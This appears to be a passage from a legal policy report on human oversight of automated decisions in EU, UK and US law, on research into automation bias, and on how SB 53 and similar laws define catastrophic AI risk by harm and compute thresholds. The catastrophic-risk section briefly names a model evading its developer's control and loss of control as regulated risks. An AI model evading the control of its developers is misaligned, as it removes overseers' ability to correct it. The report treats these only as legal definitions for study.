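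The bodies may also publish the first edition before they have dealt with criticism of it. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional rule that lets them skip the final vote on a draft that does well in consultation and leave the comments for the next version. If they use the rule here, a comment made in September 2026 that the test for automation bias is too easy might not be addressed until the second edition.

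Two other documents may help in the meantime. One is the set of guidelines on Articles 14 and 26 that the Omnibus still requires the Commission to issue. The other is ISO/IEC 42105, a draft international guide to human oversight, whose consultation closed in February 2026 according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025). Following that guide would not create a presumption of conformity with the Act.

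### The GDPR's right against automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a loan or a job application can qualify.

There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

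European data protection authorities treat a decision as solely automated under Article 22 unless a human is meaningfully involved in it. Their guidelines, adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, require that this person have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data. A clerk who approves everything does not meet this standard, even if the clerk's name is on the decision letter.

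It is hard for a rejected applicant to prove that the recruiter never read the file. Article 22 does not require the employer to record how long the recruiter spent on the file. Once the AI Act's duties apply, logs and overseers' records could provide some evidence of this.

### When a score is a decision

The human may also work for a different company from the one that runs the algorithm. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a German bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When the applicant asked for an explanation, SCHUFA gave the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

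The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases where the applicant's score was too low.

The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA itself would have had no duty to explain. Under the ruling, SCHUFA can continue to score people only if an exception in Article 22 applies. The Court doubted that the German law on scoring was a valid basis but left the question to the German court.

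The judgment doesn't set a threshold for "strongly". A bank that refuses 99% of applicants below a cutoff clearly draws strongly on the score. If it approved a third of those applicants after looking at their income, that would be much less clear.

By the same reasoning, the supplier of a tool that ranks job applicants could be a decision-maker when recruiters interview the top 20 and never open the other files. The Court has not ruled on such a case, but Workday's argument that its customers decide would not by itself settle the question in the EU.

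### The right to an explanation

People can contest a decision only if they know roughly why it went against them. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check had found her credit insufficient. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had run the check, for the reasons.

In February 2025 the Court held that Article 15 of the GDPR, on access to one's data, entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not understand either. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed with one missed payment instead of three.

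Companies can still protect trade secrets, but they can't decide on their own to withhold information. They have to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests. An Austrian law generally excluded access where it would endanger a business secret, but the Court ruled that a member state may not decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

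In its welfare example, AESIA likewise recommends that the system show a family the conditions under which it would have accepted their application. Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer of most listed high-risk systems. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it can cover decisions that a human made with the system's help.

### The UK's definition

The UK inherited Article 22 but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which came into force in February 2026. They define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

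The larger change is that companies may now make significant automated decisions on most of the grounds that justify other uses of personal data, and no longer need a contract, a specific law or consent. The old restrictions still apply mainly to sensitive data. In return, a company must tell people about these decisions, let them make representations and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention on request.

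A British employer could therefore let software reject applicants with no human involved, as long as a competent person would review the decision on request. This suits applicants who know their rights and act on them, but those who don't ask for a review are worse off than under a rule that requires a human from the start.

### California's two sets of rules

California's privacy agency approved rules on automated decision-making in 2025, and businesses must comply by 1 January 2027 for systems they already use. The rules cover significant decisions about finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

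They also state that a decision falls outside them only if a human knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. This test is more exact than the UK's, because a recruiter who has the authority but looks only at the score fails it.

If the rules apply, the business must give notice beforehand, explain its use of the technology on request and let people opt out. It does not have to offer the opt-out if it provides an appeal to a qualified human who can overturn the decision. Some hiring tools that work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate are also exempt from the opt-out requirement, so a Californian job applicant may have no right to opt out.

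California has a separate law on dismissals, SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. He had vetoed a broader bill on automated management in October 2025, partly because the privacy rules already covered some of the same ground (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). That bill would have covered hiring and promotion and also protected contractors, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. SB 947 covers only the discipline and dismissal of employees, so it would not help someone in Mobley's position.

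SB 947 prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a human reviewer must corroborate its output, using the data behind it or other information such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

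The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that flags an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer opens the personnel file and finds that the employee was on protected leave, so the employer has to drop the flag. The reviewer learned this by looking beyond the timecards, but the law also allows corroboration from the data the software itself used. A reviewer who only reread the timecards would have confirmed the absences and perhaps the dismissal.

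The law doesn't define "primarily", as the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out. An employer could call the software's output one factor among several and conclude that it doesn't have to corroborate the output or send the written notice the law otherwise requires after the decision. The employee might then never learn that software was involved. The labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors enforce the law, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027, although one legal commentary gives 1 January.

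### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI, SB 24-205, in 2024. It would have let people appeal adverse decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, SB 26-189, due to start on 1 January 2027. As of December 2026, neither law imposes any duties.

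The new law covers technology that materially influences important decisions, so a decision can still be covered when a human is involved. After an adverse outcome, people can ask to have wrong data corrected and to get a meaningful human review, but the review is required only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. A company that has rejected 100,000 applicants may well argue that reviewing all their files isn't reasonable.

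### The rules compared

The dates and duties below are those that stood in December 2026.

| Rule | Who holds the duty or right | When it applies | What the human must be able to change | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider has the duty | High-risk systems, from 2 December 2027 (listed uses) or 2 August 2028 (products) | The output in any particular case, and whether the system keeps running | Complaint to an authority, which can order corrections and impose fines |
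| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Deployer has the duty | Same systems and dates | Same, with the authority and support to do it | Same |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Affected person has the right | Now, for significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, including some scores | The decision itself | Human intervention and a chance to contest; complaint, court action, compensation |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Affected person has the right to safeguards | Now, for significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | The decision, on request | Human intervention and a chance to contest; complaint, court action, compensation |
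| California privacy rules | Business has the duty; consumer can opt out or, in some cases, appeal | From 1 January 2027 for existing systems, if technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | The decision, after reviewing the output and other relevant information | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions; enforcement by the agency or attorney general |
| California SB 947 | Employer has the duty | From 1 July 2027, for discipline and dismissal | Whether the employer may use the output | Notice and a description of the employee's data; enforcement by state and local officials |
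| Colorado SB 26-189 | Deployer has the duty; affected person can request review | From 1 January 2027, if technology materially influences an important decision | The adverse outcome, where review is commercially reasonable | Correction and reconsideration; enforcement by the attorney general |

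## Do human overseers catch the errors?

Whether human reviewers reduce mistakes depends on what share of a system's errors they catch and what share of its correct outputs they wrongly reverse. The power to override outputs therefore does not by itself make decisions more accurate.

### The break-even catch rate

Suppose a hiring tool screens 10,000 applications and gets 500 of them wrong. Reviewers check every case and catch 30% of the errors, which removes 150 and leaves 350. But they also wrongly reverse 2% of the 9,500 correct outputs, which adds 190 new errors. The total rises from 500 to 540.

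To find the break-even point, let *e* be the tool's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *w* the rate of wrongful reversals. For each case, review removes *c* × *e* errors on average and adds *w* × (1 − *e*). It therefore reduces the number of errors only if

*c* / *w* > (1 − *e*) / *e*.

With an error rate of 5%, the catch rate must be more than 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times the rate of wrongful reversals. Reviewers who wrongly reverse 2% of correct outputs have to catch more than 38% of the errors.

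| Tool's error rate | Catch rate needed, as a multiple of wrongful reversals | Catch rate needed if reviewers wrongly reverse 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8% |
| 5% | 19 | 38% |
| 1% | 99 | 198%, which is impossible |

The more accurate a tool is, the harder it is for reviewers to improve on it. If the tool errs in 1% of cases, reviewers who wrongly reverse more than about 1% of its correct outputs will add more errors than they fix, even if they catch every error the tool makes.

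This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but often they aren't. Suppose the 10,000 outputs are all rejections, and wrongly rejecting a good applicant does five times as much harm as interviewing a weak one. The required multiple then falls from 19 to 3.8, so reviewers who wrongly reverse 2% of correct rejections need to catch only 7.6% of the errors. The reviewers in the example would then do more good than harm, and a legislator could reasonably require human review of rejections even if it increased the total number of errors.

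### Doctors who see a wrong suggestion

Automation bias makes human overseers catch fewer errors. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two kinds of mistake it causes: omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, and commission errors, in which a person follows the system's wrong advice despite evidence against it.

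*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, identifies a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

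The last column of this table applies the break-even calculation to those 40 mammograms. It assumes that the radiologists' average rates held for them.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Estimated errors in 40 (suggestions alone: 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 15.3 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 14.3 |
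| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 11.5 |

On this rough estimate, only the very experienced radiologists did better than someone who copied every suggestion, and only slightly. They had many errors to catch, because 30% of the suggestions were wrong. To improve on a tool that erred in 5% of cases, the radiologists would have had to change correct suggestions to wrong ones much less often. But the researchers had deliberately earned the radiologists' trust with 10 correct answers, and the figures don't show how well the same people would have rated the mammograms without suggestions.

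In a randomised crossover study, Wang and colleagues (2023) had 40 clinicians diagnose torn knee ligaments from MRI scans both with and without AI. Bauer (2026) reports in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors the clinicians made with AI assistance. This is a share of their errors rather than of all the scans they read, and it does not show that the AI did more harm than good, because a tool can cause some mistakes and prevent a larger number of others.

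Clinicians sometimes catch most of a machine's errors. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of automated heart-trace readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases and presumably rejected it in the rest. The errors led to unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases. The catch rate in these medical studies ranges from about 20% to about 75%, so an employer or hospital can't know its own staff's rate without measuring it.

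Making overseers aware of automation bias, as the AI Act requires, probably helps only a little. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

### Risk scores and the people who use them

US courts use risk scores to help decide whether to hold defendants in jail before trial. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested how such a score changes people's predictions. They trained a model on records of defendants whom courts had released, so they knew who had later been arrested again or missed a court date. They then recruited 554 members of the public online. Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated each defendant's risk of either outcome. A randomly chosen group also saw the model's score.

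Participants without the score wrongly predicted a violation for 17.7% of the defendants who did not commit one. This false positive rate fell to 14.8% among participants who saw the score, but it was 10.1% for the model alone, so people's changes made the score's predictions worse. Only 23.7% of the participants who saw the score were more accurate than it was, and those who said they simply followed it did best on average.

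Participants also could not tell when to rely on the score. Their ratings of its accuracy were not significantly related to its actual accuracy on the defendants they saw. The more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse they tended to do. This is a serious problem for any law that relies on people to override a tool selectively, because they need to know which outputs to distrust.

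Human review can also introduce bias. Green and Chen compared estimates of defendants' risk from people who saw a model's risk score and people who didn't. When the score was higher than the average estimate of people who hadn't seen it, seeing it moved the average estimate towards the score by a mean of 68% of the difference for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants. There was no such gap when the score was lower.

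Participants also predicted a higher risk than the model in 30.0% of predictions about Black defendants and 22.0% of those about white defendants. Green and Chen found that features such as prior arrests and convictions explained these increases better than race did. The model already accounted for these features, so participants were in effect counting them twice. Because Black defendants in the data had more prior arrests on average, the double counting affected them more.

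The participants were not judges, who have training and face real consequences. But evidence from courts is not much more encouraging. Kentucky began requiring risk scores in all pretrial release decisions in 2011. According to research that Green and Chen cite, the score recommended immediate release without payment for 90% of defendants, but the actual rate rose only slightly, to 35%, before falling back towards its old level. Judges clearly overrode the score often. Some of these overrides may have been justified, since a judge can know things the score leaves out, but Green cites other studies in which judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

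In a study that Green cites, police officers in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. However, an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that child protection staff overrode many of a risk tool's errors.

### Hundreds of experiments combined

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools results from more than 100 experiments, so it depends less on any one group of radiologists or online workers. On average, people working with AI did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

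Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, which covered 1,955 results from 420 papers as of 26 October 2026. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people working alone. But in the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations.

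How much this matters for regulation depends on what would happen without the human or the tool. If recruiters would otherwise read every CV unaided, the 0.53 figure suggests that adding a tool helps. If the employer would otherwise let the tool decide alone, finding out whether a recruiter helps requires comparing the combination with the tool alone. Comparing the combination with the better of the two is a stricter test than either, so a combination can fail it and still improve on what the employer did before.

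The 2024 meta-analysis found that human-AI combinations gained where people alone outperformed the AI and lost where the AI outperformed people, as expected from the break-even condition. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, infer that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. That doesn't quite follow, because people's results can improve even as they fall further behind an improving tool. In a follow-up experiment by Green and Chen, participants' accuracy rose about as much as the accuracy of the score they saw.

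The results also vary widely around the averages. Statistical tests indicate that more than 90% of this variation comes from real differences between experiments rather than chance. For the 2026 analysis, AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The experiments cover creative work as well as decisions, and writing a story with an AI model is not much like reviewing 400 rejected applications. The meta-analyses are therefore good evidence against assuming that a human with a tool must do better than either alone, but they don't measure what share of errors a human would catch in any particular job.

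### What improves the results

In the follow-up study *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tested several ways of presenting a risk score. 1,156 people made predictions about defendants and 732 predicted whether borrowers would repay loans, with each participant judging 40 cases. Green and Chen measured how much of the gap between unaided people and the model each presentation closed, where 0 means no better than unaided people and 1 means as good as the model.

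| Arrangement | Gap closed, defendants | Gap closed, loans |
|---|---|---|
| Participants see the score with the profile | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Participants make a prediction, then see the score and revise | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Participants see the score, then learn the outcome of each case | 0.01 | 0.33 |

Making a prediction before seeing the score worked best, and it reduced the racial gap in the score's influence by 81.5%. Even so, participants were less accurate than the model and could not judge its accuracy. This arrangement also requires the reviewer to assess each case from scratch, which is the work that many employers buy a tool to avoid.

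Feedback made results worse, probably because participants learned only whether each person had violated release or defaulted. After the first case, many of them started predicting risks of 0% or 100%. But about three in ten people with a 30% risk will default, so one default doesn't show that 30% was a bad estimate. Feedback on a reviewer's record over several hundred cases might work better, but Green and Chen did not test it.

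The evidence on explanations is mixed. Green and Chen told some participants which features had raised or lowered the score, but this did not make the participants more accurate. Green cites other experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. But the 2026 meta-analysis found that AI improved people's performance more in experiments where it gave an explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is only an association, since those experiments may have differed in other ways.

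Independent information should help reviewers catch errors, because a reviewer who sees only what the tool saw has little basis for disagreeing with it. For example, if the tool marks an employee as absent, a reviewer who finds protected leave in the personnel file can catch the error without becoming more suspicious of correct outputs. Reviewers can therefore catch more errors without wrongly reversing more correct outputs.

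Reviewers also need time and authority. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists time, resources and clear responsibilities among the organisational conditions for effective oversight, and stresses that overseers must be able to recognise when action is necessary and have the power to take it. The framework came from a seminar of researchers from several disciplines, not from an experiment that varied reviewers' time. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each override. This may prevent careless reversals, but it also makes it easier to agree with the tool, so an agency would have to check that reviewers were not also catching fewer of the tool's errors.

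An employer can measure both rates with test cases that have known answers. The Spanish guide's "forced error" mode, which produces wrong outputs on purpose, would help measure the catch rate. The employer also needs test cases in which the tool is right, to measure wrongful reversals. The number of overrides alone does not show whether reviewers improve the results. In the invented example, reviewers reverse 340 of 10,000 outputs, which looks like active oversight, but they make the results worse.

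The test has to be fairly large. If reviewers catch 30 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 21% to 40%, which includes the break-even rate of 38%. If they catch 120 of 400, the range narrows to about 26% to 35%, so the employer can conclude that the review is failing.

People could instead review only the cases where the tool is most likely to be wrong. Suppose half of the 500 errors fall among the 1,000 applications about which the tool is least certain. The error rate there is 25%, so the catch rate only has to be more than three times the rate of wrongful reversals for review to reduce errors. The same reviewers, with the same 30% and 2% rates, would catch 75 errors and add 15. The total would fall from 500 to 440, and they would read a tenth as many files. In the 2026 meta-analysis, combinations in which people and AI divided the work also tended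 to do better. But nobody would check the 250 errors about which the tool was more confident, and the method fails if the tool's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy.

### The case that oversight rules make things worse

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches fail. An agency can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a token reviewer. Officials who have discretion often use it badly. None of the policies that call for meaningful input defines it precisely. Its usual components (power to override the tool, understanding of it and independence from it) either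 don't improve decisions or are very hard to achieve.

Green also claims that the rules do harm because they make it acceptable to use tools that would otherwise be too unreliable or unfair. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, its accuracy and fairness matter and judges' discretion is a poor substitute for them.

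The survey predates the final AI Act, under which oversight can't make up for an inaccurate tool. That rule partly answers Green's objection for high-risk systems in the EU. Much of the evidence he relies on also comes from experiments with members of the public. But the burden of proof still seems to belong with governments. A government that justifies a doubtful tool by pointing to its human reviewers should be able to show that those reviewers catch errors.

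The first known US arrest caused by a faulty facial recognition match illustrates both parts of the argument. Detroit police arrested a Black man solely because of a match that, in Green's account, was clearly wrong. Humans were in the loop, since officers had to act before the match could have any effect, but they did not stop the error. Detroit's police chief later acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that error rate, the break-even condition is very easy to meet, and an officer who rejected every match would have been right far more often than one who accepted them all.

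The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, as did the police chief, who said, "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green accepts that they could have investigated more thoroughly, but he assigns more responsibility to the chief and the companies, who put an inaccurate system into use in a city with a large Black population despite evidence that such systems perform poorly on Black faces.

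The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the organisations behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened. A recruiter with 72 seconds per file could easily end up taking the blame in this way. The AI Act reduces the danger somewhat by placing its duties on providers and deployers rather than the individual overseer, but an employer can still discipline the recruiter.

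Defenders of human oversight can reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. Green himself cites the philosophical argument that justice to individuals requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics or context. He also cites studies in which people found algorithmic decisions less fair than human ones and felt dehumanised by them. A person can listen to an applicant, give reasons and answer for the result. If these things matter in themselves, a reviewer who adds a few errors may still be worth having, and the break-even calculation isn't enough to decide whether to keep one.

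This is a good argument for some kinds of oversight, but not for a reviewer who approves everything. Someone who never reads the file offers no respect, hears no objections and can't explain the decision. The argument is strongest for appeals, in which the affected person can supply facts that the tool never had. For the same reason, appeals may also produce better corrections than routine checks of every output. But as Green points out, many people don't know how to appeal or can't afford to.

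### Oversight of the whole system

Some errors are almost invisible in a single case. A recruiter who sees one rejected applicant aged 55 can't tell whether the tool disadvantages older people, but an analyst who compares rejection rates across 10,000 applicants might. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish three types of oversight. In real-time oversight, someone corrects individual outputs. In systemic oversight, specialists look for patterns and redesign or retrain the system. In compliance oversight, officers enforce legal and contractual duties. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one patient's report while a safety officer tracks whether the tool's accuracy declines over several months.

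Systemic oversight avoids much of the break-even problem. Fixing the fault that causes 100 of the tool's 500 errors removes all 100 without a reviewer having to recognise each one. The specialists still have to test the fix, since it could introduce new errors. They also need reliable outcome data, which are hard to get in hiring because an employer never learns how well rejected applicants would have done the job. People already affected by the errors benefit only if the organisation reopens their cases.

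Green would go further and require the main check before an agency adopts a tool. Under his proposal for "institutional oversight", the agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the tool improves people's decisions. It would publish the justification and could not use the tool until the public had reviewed and approved it. If the tool violated fundamental rights or was untrustworthy, adding a human reviewer would not make it acceptable.

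Requiring evidence and a public vote before a tool is adopted would have forced Detroit's police to defend a system with a 96% error rate before using it. It would also slow the adoption of good tools, and it gives little guidance on private employers, which don't normally need public approval to buy software. But the evidence requirement could apply to them without the vote. A company that relies on human review could test its reviewers on cases with known answers, publish both rates and compare the results with those of the tool alone.

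## When does a law treat harm from AI as catastrophic?

A law against mass casualties from AI has to define a harm that no one has yet seen and identify the developers who might cause it. California, New York and Illinois define the harm with figures for casualties and dollar losses, while the EU's definition is broader and has no figures. All four identify developers mainly by how much computation they used to train a model.

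### California's definition

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm has to arise from a single incident. According to the text in AGORA, the model must also do one of three things in that incident:

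- provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition concerns a risk, so it applies before anyone is hurt. A 1% chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people is surely material and a one-in-a-billion chance surely isn't, but the statute sets no minimum probability.

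The item on cyberattacks and crimes oddly seems to exclude attacks that a human supervises. If a criminal used a model to break into a hospital network, approved every step and caused $2 billion in damage, the attack would seem to fall outside this item. It would be covered if the criminal had typed one instruction and left the model to do the rest unsupervised. Legislators may have wanted to single out what is new about AI, since criminal law already covers the hacker. But the developer would need much the same tests and safeguards in both cases.

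Some accidents may fall outside the definition too. For example, a model with permission to run a power grid could misread a sensor and cause a blackout that kills 60 people. The model would not have attacked anything or evaded anyone's control, and murder normally requires a guilty state of mind. SB 53 doesn't specify how a court would establish that a model had one.

The definition also excludes information that people can find in substantially similar form without an AI model. A developer therefore doesn't have to treat a model as a catastrophic risk just because it can repeat a textbook. A model that assembles fifty public papers into a working protocol is a harder case, because the protocol itself may not be public. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from the model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute.

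These figures developed from SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of SB 53. SB 1047 defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from such weapons. The definition also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight, as well as other grave harms of comparable severity. SB 53 specified a number for "mass casualties", doubled the damage threshold and dropped the category of other grave harms.

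### New York and Illinois

New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 repeat California's figures, three kinds of conduct and exclusions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, although some duties in Illinois start a year later.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes intangible property in its definition of property, but does not count a fall in the value of shares as damage. If a model stole a company's source code and the share price then fell by $3 billion, the fall would not make the theft catastrophic, though the loss of the code might. The act also exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research on AI.

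The nearly identical definitions in California, New York and Illinois help developers, who can use one definition in all three states. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, any developer covered in California or New York will almost certainly be covered in Illinois if it operates there. The similarity also means that the three laws share the same gaps.

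### Systemic risk in the EU

The AI Act defines systemic risk without specifying a number of deaths or a sum of money. As quoted in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the definition requires that the risk be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and that it can spread at scale. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".

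The harm does not have to come from a single incident. A model that introduced the same bias into thousands of products might qualify even if nobody was injured, because discrimination violates fundamental rights.

The EU's Code of Practice specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. One developer's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) treats these four as its primary categories and commits the company to look for others. The Code is voluntary, as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* explains, and providers can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

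Three of the four resemble the conduct listed in SB 53. But "cyber offence" doesn't depend on a lack of human oversight, so the hospital attack could count even if the criminal supervised it closely. Harmful manipulation, such as deceiving voters on a large scale, has no counterpart in the state definitions.

### Who is covered

In the three states, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers in New York.

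The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates prevents a rich technology company from avoiding these duties by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with little revenue.

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, regardless of the provider's revenue. The provider can try to rebut this presumption, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a ground for rebuttal, because it reasons that a model with safeguards still poses risks that the provider has to manage. It can also designate a model below 10^25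 FLOP if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

| | California, New York, Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | No figure; a significant impact on the EU market |
| Single incident required | Yes | No |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 FLOP |
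| Effect of the compute threshold | Decisive | A presumption that the provider can rebut; the Commission can add models below it |
| Revenue threshold | More than $500 million a year, for the heavier duties | None |

### A model between the two thresholds

For many large language models, a developer can estimate the training computation with a short formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

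Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. The factor of 6 comes from the roughly two operations per parameter needed to process each token, plus about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token needs less computation.

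A dense model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens requires

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is almost ten times the EU threshold but 4% below California's. Suppose the developer then adds 5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The total rises to 1.01 × 10^26, so the model becomes a frontier model in California. If the developer planned the extra training from the start, it was already a frontier developer when it began training, because SB 53 includes developers who intend to use that much computation.

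The Commission's non-binding guidelines also allow developers to estimate the computing power used in training from their hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. For example, the main training run would take about 112 days on 20,000 chips that each run at 50% of a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. Pinsent Masons points out that the Act's preamble assumes providers know in advance whether they will cross the threshold, because they have to reserve the computing power first.

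The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30% either way, which for this model's main training run gives a range of about 6.7 × 10^25 to 12.5 × 10^25. The whole range is above the EU threshold, but California's threshold of 10^26 lies inside it. SB 53's definitions include no such margin, so a developer this close to the threshold would be wise to assume that the law applies.

### Who does the later training

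Like SB 53, the New York and Illinois laws count the developer's own later training, including reinforcement learning, towards the threshold. The EU also counts computation a developer uses to generate unpublished training data, including data the developer discards. If a model writes 100 practice answers and the developer trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. Safety tests and failed experiments don't count.

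Suppose instead that the developer publishes the weights of its 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP model, and a different company adds the 5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The new model is above 10^26 if the original run is included. But California defines a frontier developer by the computation that "the person has used" or intends to use, and the second company used only a twentieth of the total, so it probably has no duties under SB 53. The original developer has none either, because its own model is below the threshold. The definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lacks the phrase "the person has used", which leaves more room to argue that the second company is covered.

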